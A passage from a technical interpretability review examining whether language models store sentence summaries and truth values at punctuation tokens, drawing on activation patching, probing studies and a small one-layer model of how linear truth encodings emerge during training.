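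The DeepSeek result is puzzling for a similar reason. Chauhan and colleagues found that punctuation was sufficient but not necessary in the last layer. After that layer, punctuation should be both necessary and sufficient if the model answers from a punctuation mark, and neither if it answers from another token.

Their patching experiment from the previous section gives better evidence about full stops. They replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, about 60 percent of answers matched the transplanted sentence when the replacement was made at layer 4, compared with just above 20 percent at most layers. The visible text doesn't mention Ben, so the full stop evidently carries some of the sentence's content at layer 4. In Gemma, the same replacement had almost no effect.

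### What zeroing and fine-tuning can hide

Setting a full stop's activation to zero removes any summary stored there, along with the information that the token is a full stop and, in GPT-2, its position in the text. The next layer then receives the same constant input at every zeroed position, which never happens when the model runs normally. Accuracy may fall because the model can no longer detect where one premise ends and the next begins, even if the full stops held no summary.

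One of the study's experiments suggests that such disruption matters. It set the full stops' activations in layer 4 of GPT-2 to zero and left the question mark's intact. Accuracy was high when few of the other tokens kept their activations and fell as more of them did, so accuracy in this setting doesn't simply measure how much information remains. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark.

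Zeroing can also make a position look less important than it is, because later parts of the network may compensate. The published version of the study gives this as a reason for testing sufficiency as well as necessity. A gentler test would replace the activation at each full stop with the average activation across full stops, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas. The model would still receive a recognisable full stop, but without the details of the particular sentence.

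The models could hardly do the task before fine-tuning, so any use of punctuation afterwards may have developed during that training. Chauhan and colleagues also updated all of GPT-2's weights but used small adapters for DeepSeek and Gemma, which could explain GPT-2's greater reliance on punctuation.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest instead that models with short context windows, which limit how much text they can read at once, compress information earlier. This doesn't fit their own figures well, because punctuation mattered more in DeepSeek, which has a 16,000-token window, than in Gemma, which has an 8,000-token window. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, expected summaries to become more important as context windows grow. A comparison of three models that also differ in size, design and training can't settle the question.

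### What punctuation holds in models without this fine-tuning

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's activations from all layers into one vector e(i) and trained a copy of the language model to reproduce the text before the token from that vector alone. The score for token i is

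C(i) = −log P(w(1), …, w(i−1) | e(i))

where w(1) to w(i−1) are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the text is easy to recover. On Wikipedia passages, punctuation and words like "the" had the lowest scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested, while nouns had among the highest.

This fits the idea that neutral tokens have more room for context. However, a full stop can store the words "The city of Chicago is in Canada" without storing whether they are true. The decoder is also a whole language model, so unlike a linear truth probe, it can fill in likely words from a few clues.

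In a second experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation from the text itself. Across four models, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Deleting common function words lowered accuracy more in every case except Mistral-7B on BABILong, where the two drops were almost equal.

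The larger losses on long texts are consistent with punctuation storing a summary, but they don't test this directly, because deleting a full stop also makes the text harder to parse. The model may also store the same information at the next word when the full stop is missing, so the small losses on MMLU don't show that punctuation is unimportant when it is present.

### How long the information lasts

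To follow information from one full stop to the next, *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row. Each description had four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. The researchers recorded the activation in layer 45 of 64 at each sentence's full stop. They chose full stops partly because early tests suggested that traits were easier to read there than at random tokens.

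At each full stop, a probe combining four linear classifiers predicted the traits of all the characters described so far. It learned which classifiers to use for each character. The probe was almost always right about the current character, and it also did well on the previous character throughout the four sentences describing the current one. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable far into the text.

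The model encodes the previous character's trait differently from the current one's. The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so they use largely separate directions. The model may also encode truth differently at later positions, since Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained at a statement's full stop can do much worse at a later colon. To measure how long truth information stays decodable, researchers would need to train new probes at the later positions.

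Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether the model uses the older information. In shorter prompts such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", they patched all the tokens of one sentence, including its full stop, and asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Patching Alice's sentence changed the answer, but patching Bob's had almost no effect, although Bob's tokens also contain information about Alice's trait. Patching Bob's sentence did affect the answer when the question was who came after Alice. The model uses the information about Alice at Bob's tokens to work out their order, but not to recall her trait. Similarly, the model may not use a truth value even if it remains readable for several sentences.

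### From sentiment and rules to factual truth

The sentiment results only partly apply to truth. A word like "hates" already carries sentiment, so the comma after the phrase only has to receive a copy of it. The truth value of "The city of Chicago is in Canada" can't be determined before "Canada", where the model can first compare the two places. The equal split between phrases and commas doesn't show how much of the truth signal later tokens get from "Canada" and how much from the full stop.

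The logic problems seem closer to a test of truth information because their answers are "true", "false" and "unknown", but their full stops may carry only the content of the premises, without any judgement of truth. Checking a statement about Chicago requires comparing the text with what the model learned in training, and none of these experiments tests that.

The amount of text after the full stop may also matter. In Marks and Tegmark's prompts, "This statement is:" immediately follows the full stop. In the sentiment stories, full stops had their smallest relative effect when no extra text followed. Truth experiments with such short prompts may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on the full stop in longer texts. DeepSeek and Gemma also differed, so we can't assume that all models rely on it.

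These studies make it plausible that some models store a statement's truth value at the full stop for later use, but they don't measure how much the models depend on it. A direct test would place statements of fact at varying distances before a request for a verdict, then replace the activation at each full stop with an average one, with the same replacement at the final word for comparison. If the model relies on a truth value stored at the full stop, replacing that activation should change many verdicts, probably more at longer distances. If the model instead goes back to the words "Chicago" and "Canada", the replacement should make little difference at any distance.

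## A small model that shows why truth would be carried forward

Language models are trained only to predict the next token, so carrying a truth value past the end of a statement must improve later predictions. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that it does, because false sentences tend to be followed by different text than true ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in a model small enough to analyse by hand.

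They start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

Their evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked whether the text presents each event as having happened. Among 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09 percent were "certain-false". If one event in an article has this label, the chance that another does is about 4 percent, roughly twice the overall rate. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a sentence containing a certain-false event can still be true. "The army did not attack" contains such an event, but may well be true. The figures may therefore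 show that denials, rather than false statements, cluster in the same articles.

### What the model gains by knowing

Each artificial example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. An example is "Chicago, United States, Toronto, Canada". Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from all the attributes. No token marks which kind of example it is, so the model can find out only by comparing the first attribute with what it has memorised. The "true" attribute here is the one that most often follows a subject in training.

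Suppose half the examples are true, there are 100 attributes, and the model has memorised all the facts. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the attribute that comes next.

| | Model that ignores the first pair | Model that knows whether the example is true |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of g(x′) in a true example | 0.505 | 1 |
| Probability of g(x′) in a false example | 0.505 | 0.01 |
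| Average loss in true examples | 0.99 bits | 0 bits |
| Average loss in false examples | 7.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Average loss overall | 4.28 bits | 3.32 bits |

Knowing whether the example is true saves 0.96 bits. The first pair reveals this almost perfectly, since a random attribute is correct only once in 100 draws. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

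This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, the value in most of the experiments. The model predicts y′ at the second subject, so information about whether the first pair was true improves its prediction there. The same information doesn't help at the first attribute, because the next subject is random.

### How one layer compares the attribute with the memorised fact

In the simplest version of the model, every token has its own coordinate. The vector e(x) marks the token x, p(t) marks position t, and u(y) is the output coordinate that raises the probability of y. Attention weights all available positions equally. At position t, the activation before normalization is

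e(z(t)) + p(t) + (1/t) Σ (over s ≤ t) W [e(z(s)) + p(s)]

where z(s) is the token at position s and W is the only matrix the model learns. The layer then divides this vector by its length, which is a simple form of layer normalization, and the output coordinates become the scores for the next token.

After training, W has approximately this effect on subjects and attributes:

W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

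W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

All four constants are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. A subject thus subtracts itself and predicts its correct attribute. An attribute adds its own subject and subtracts itself from the prediction. W also adds terms that depend only on position, which the following example sets to zero. With all four constants equal to 1, the comparison works like this:

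1. After "Chicago, United States", the contributions of the two tokens cancel, so their sum is zero.
2. After "Chicago, Canada", the sum is −e(Chicago) + e(Toronto) + u(United States) − u(Canada). Nothing cancels, and the sum has length 2.
3. At the attribute, attention halves this sum and adds it to e(y) + p(2). The squared length of the result is 2 for the true pair and 3 for the false one.
4. Normalization divides by √2 or √3. The coordinate for position 2, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one.

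A linear probe that uses only this coordinate, with a cut-off at 0.64, classifies every pair correctly. No linear probe can do this before normalization, for the same reason that none can separate the averaged embeddings of the Toronto and Paris sentences in the first section. Ravfogel and colleagues prove both results.

The true and false cases also separate at the second subject, where the difference affects the prediction in two ways. Suppose the second subject is "Paris". If the first pair was false, the activation is longer, so normalization shrinks the score for "France" by about 12 percent. The prediction left over from "Chicago" also gives "United States" the same score as "France". If the first pair was true, the score for "United States" has cancelled out, so "France" has the highest score.

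Even in this tiny model, a probe can decode truth from information that the model doesn't use. The output scores don't depend on the position coordinate that the probe reads, so erasing it after normalization would leave the prediction unchanged. At the first attribute, truth is decodable but no later computation uses it, because the model has only one layer. The probe also reads a different coordinate at each position, so a probe fitted at the attribute can fail at the second subject. Poulis and colleagues found a similar failure between a statement's full stop and a later colon, although real models don't keep position in such neatly separate coordinates.

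### Facts first, truth later

In the main training experiments, the model also learned its embeddings and attention weights. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99 percent of the examples were true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with probability near 1, even when the first pair was false. Truth became linearly decodable at the second subject only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in false examples. This order makes sense, because the model can't compare an attribute with a fact it hasn't memorised. The delay was longer when false examples were rarer, but truth still became decodable when they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

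With learned attention, truth was much easier to read at the second subject than at the attribute. In the standard setting, Ravfogel and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject and 0.57 at the attribute. When they varied the number of subjects and the width of the model, AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 at the second subject and from 0.50 to 0.62 at the attribute, provided activations had at least 64 coordinates. With 32 coordinates, both positions were at chance.

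A model with more layers can use a result computed at the attribute. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed truth at the attribute and copied it to the second subject in the next layer.

It is less clear that correlated truth produces the mechanism. When attention is fixed, the same structure appears even if every example is true, although knowing whether an example is true then doesn't help prediction. A likely reason is that equal attention brings "United States" from the first pair into the prediction for the second, where it is wrong, and the structure subtracts it. In the proof of how training produces W, the false examples contribute only negligible terms. The truth signal could therefore be a by-product of this subtraction.

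When the model can learn its attention weights and is trained only on true examples, it learns to ignore the first pair, and no truth signal appears. This shows that false examples matter in this setting, but not that the truth values of the pairs must be correlated. The paper doesn't report a direct control, which would keep the same share of false attributes but decide the truth of each pair independently.

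### Tests on real sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers with MLP blocks on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They joined two statements that were either both true or both false, using one type of fact at a time. The models again memorised the facts before they learned to separate true from false linearly, and by the end of training this separation was almost perfect in the last layer. The effect therefore also occurs with ordinary wording and MLP blocks, but the researchers still built the correlation into the data.

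They tested the hypothesis on Llama-3-8B by placing true or false sentences before a statement about the language someone speaks. The model gave the correct language about 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. This fits the hypothesis, but all the sentences were about languages, so the model might have inferred only that names are a poor guide to languages in this text. A stricter test would use false sentences about another subject, such as capital cities.

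In the same model, adding three times the average difference between true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. The researchers added it at every token position, so the result doesn't show which position matters. The direction also came from one type of fact and may not represent truth in general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering along domain-specific directions raised models' confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along a direction shared between domains made performance slightly worse.

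Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two training phases in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, using checkpoints from different points in its training. Each input had four statements, and a probe on the last statement predicted whether the earlier ones were true or false.

| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | AUROC for the truth of the earlier statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
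| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The final AUROC shows that information about the truth of earlier statements is available later in the text, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two phases largely overlap, since most of the rise in both columns happens by step 20,000. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because the model encounters new facts throughout training. Another complication comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which gave models examples of obviously true and false claims and then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what merely sounds true.

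The one-layer mechanism doesn't seem to carry over. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization makes truth linearly separable in Pythia, but truth did become readable gradually over many layers. This agrees better with Poulis and colleagues, who think that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has not yet computed a general truth direction in its early layers. The small model also has just one type of fact and no negation, so it can't explain how a model comes to represent the truth of "Chicago is not in Canada".

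### False claims that many people repeat

Random errors make the artificial task easier than the real one. With 512 attributes and half the examples true, the correct attribute follows its subject about 500 times as often as any particular wrong one. Real misconceptions are often specific and widely repeated, and a model may memorise them as it does facts.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. Each model's score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and to every error the generator could have produced. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50 percent. With random errors, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 percent.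 When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the models scored 44 to 49 percent, so none preferred the correct solution. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to differences in length.

These experiments measured outputs and did not probe activations. But they suggest that a comparison with memorised facts could fail on consistent falsehoods, because the model may have no clear preference for the correct version. A probe trained on such a model might detect agreement with the most common claim, which counts as true in the artificial data.

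### From the attribute to the full stop

For "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the account predicts that truth becomes available from "Canada" onwards, wherever it helps with a later prediction. This fits the patching results at the final word. The full stop is also plausible, because the model predicts the start of the next sentence there, and a writer may follow a false claim with a correction. But the artificial data contain no punctuation, so they give no reason to favour the full stop over "Canada" or the first words of the next sentence.

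The model may not need to store truth at any position between the first attribute and the second subject. With one layer, it compares the first subject and attribute when it reaches the second subject, and a large model could do the same.

In longer texts, one reason to compute each statement's truth separately is that false statements can cancel out. With all four constants equal, the contributions of the false pairs "Chicago, Canada" and "Toronto, United States" cancel exactly, so a later token that attends equally to both would get the same result as from two true pairs. The model could avoid this by comparing each subject with its attribute before mixing information from different statements. The end of each statement is a natural place to do that, but the final word would work as well as the full stop.

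The artificial data also can't distinguish the truth of a statement from the reliability of the text around it, because the two attributes in each example are either both correct or both random. A true sentence in a mostly false text would separate truth from reliability. Applying a probe trained on isolated statements at that sentence's full stop would show which of the two the probe had learned to detect.

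A small extension of the model could test the role of punctuation. Researchers could put the same neutral token after every attribute, include several pairs in each example, and train models with at least two layers. Suppose truth became readable at the neutral token, and replacing the activation there changed later predictions more than replacing the activation at the attribute. The model would then have learned, without instruction, to rely on a token that works like a full stop. Researchers could then make the truth of each pair independent of the others, to test whether this reliance depends on false statements occurring together.
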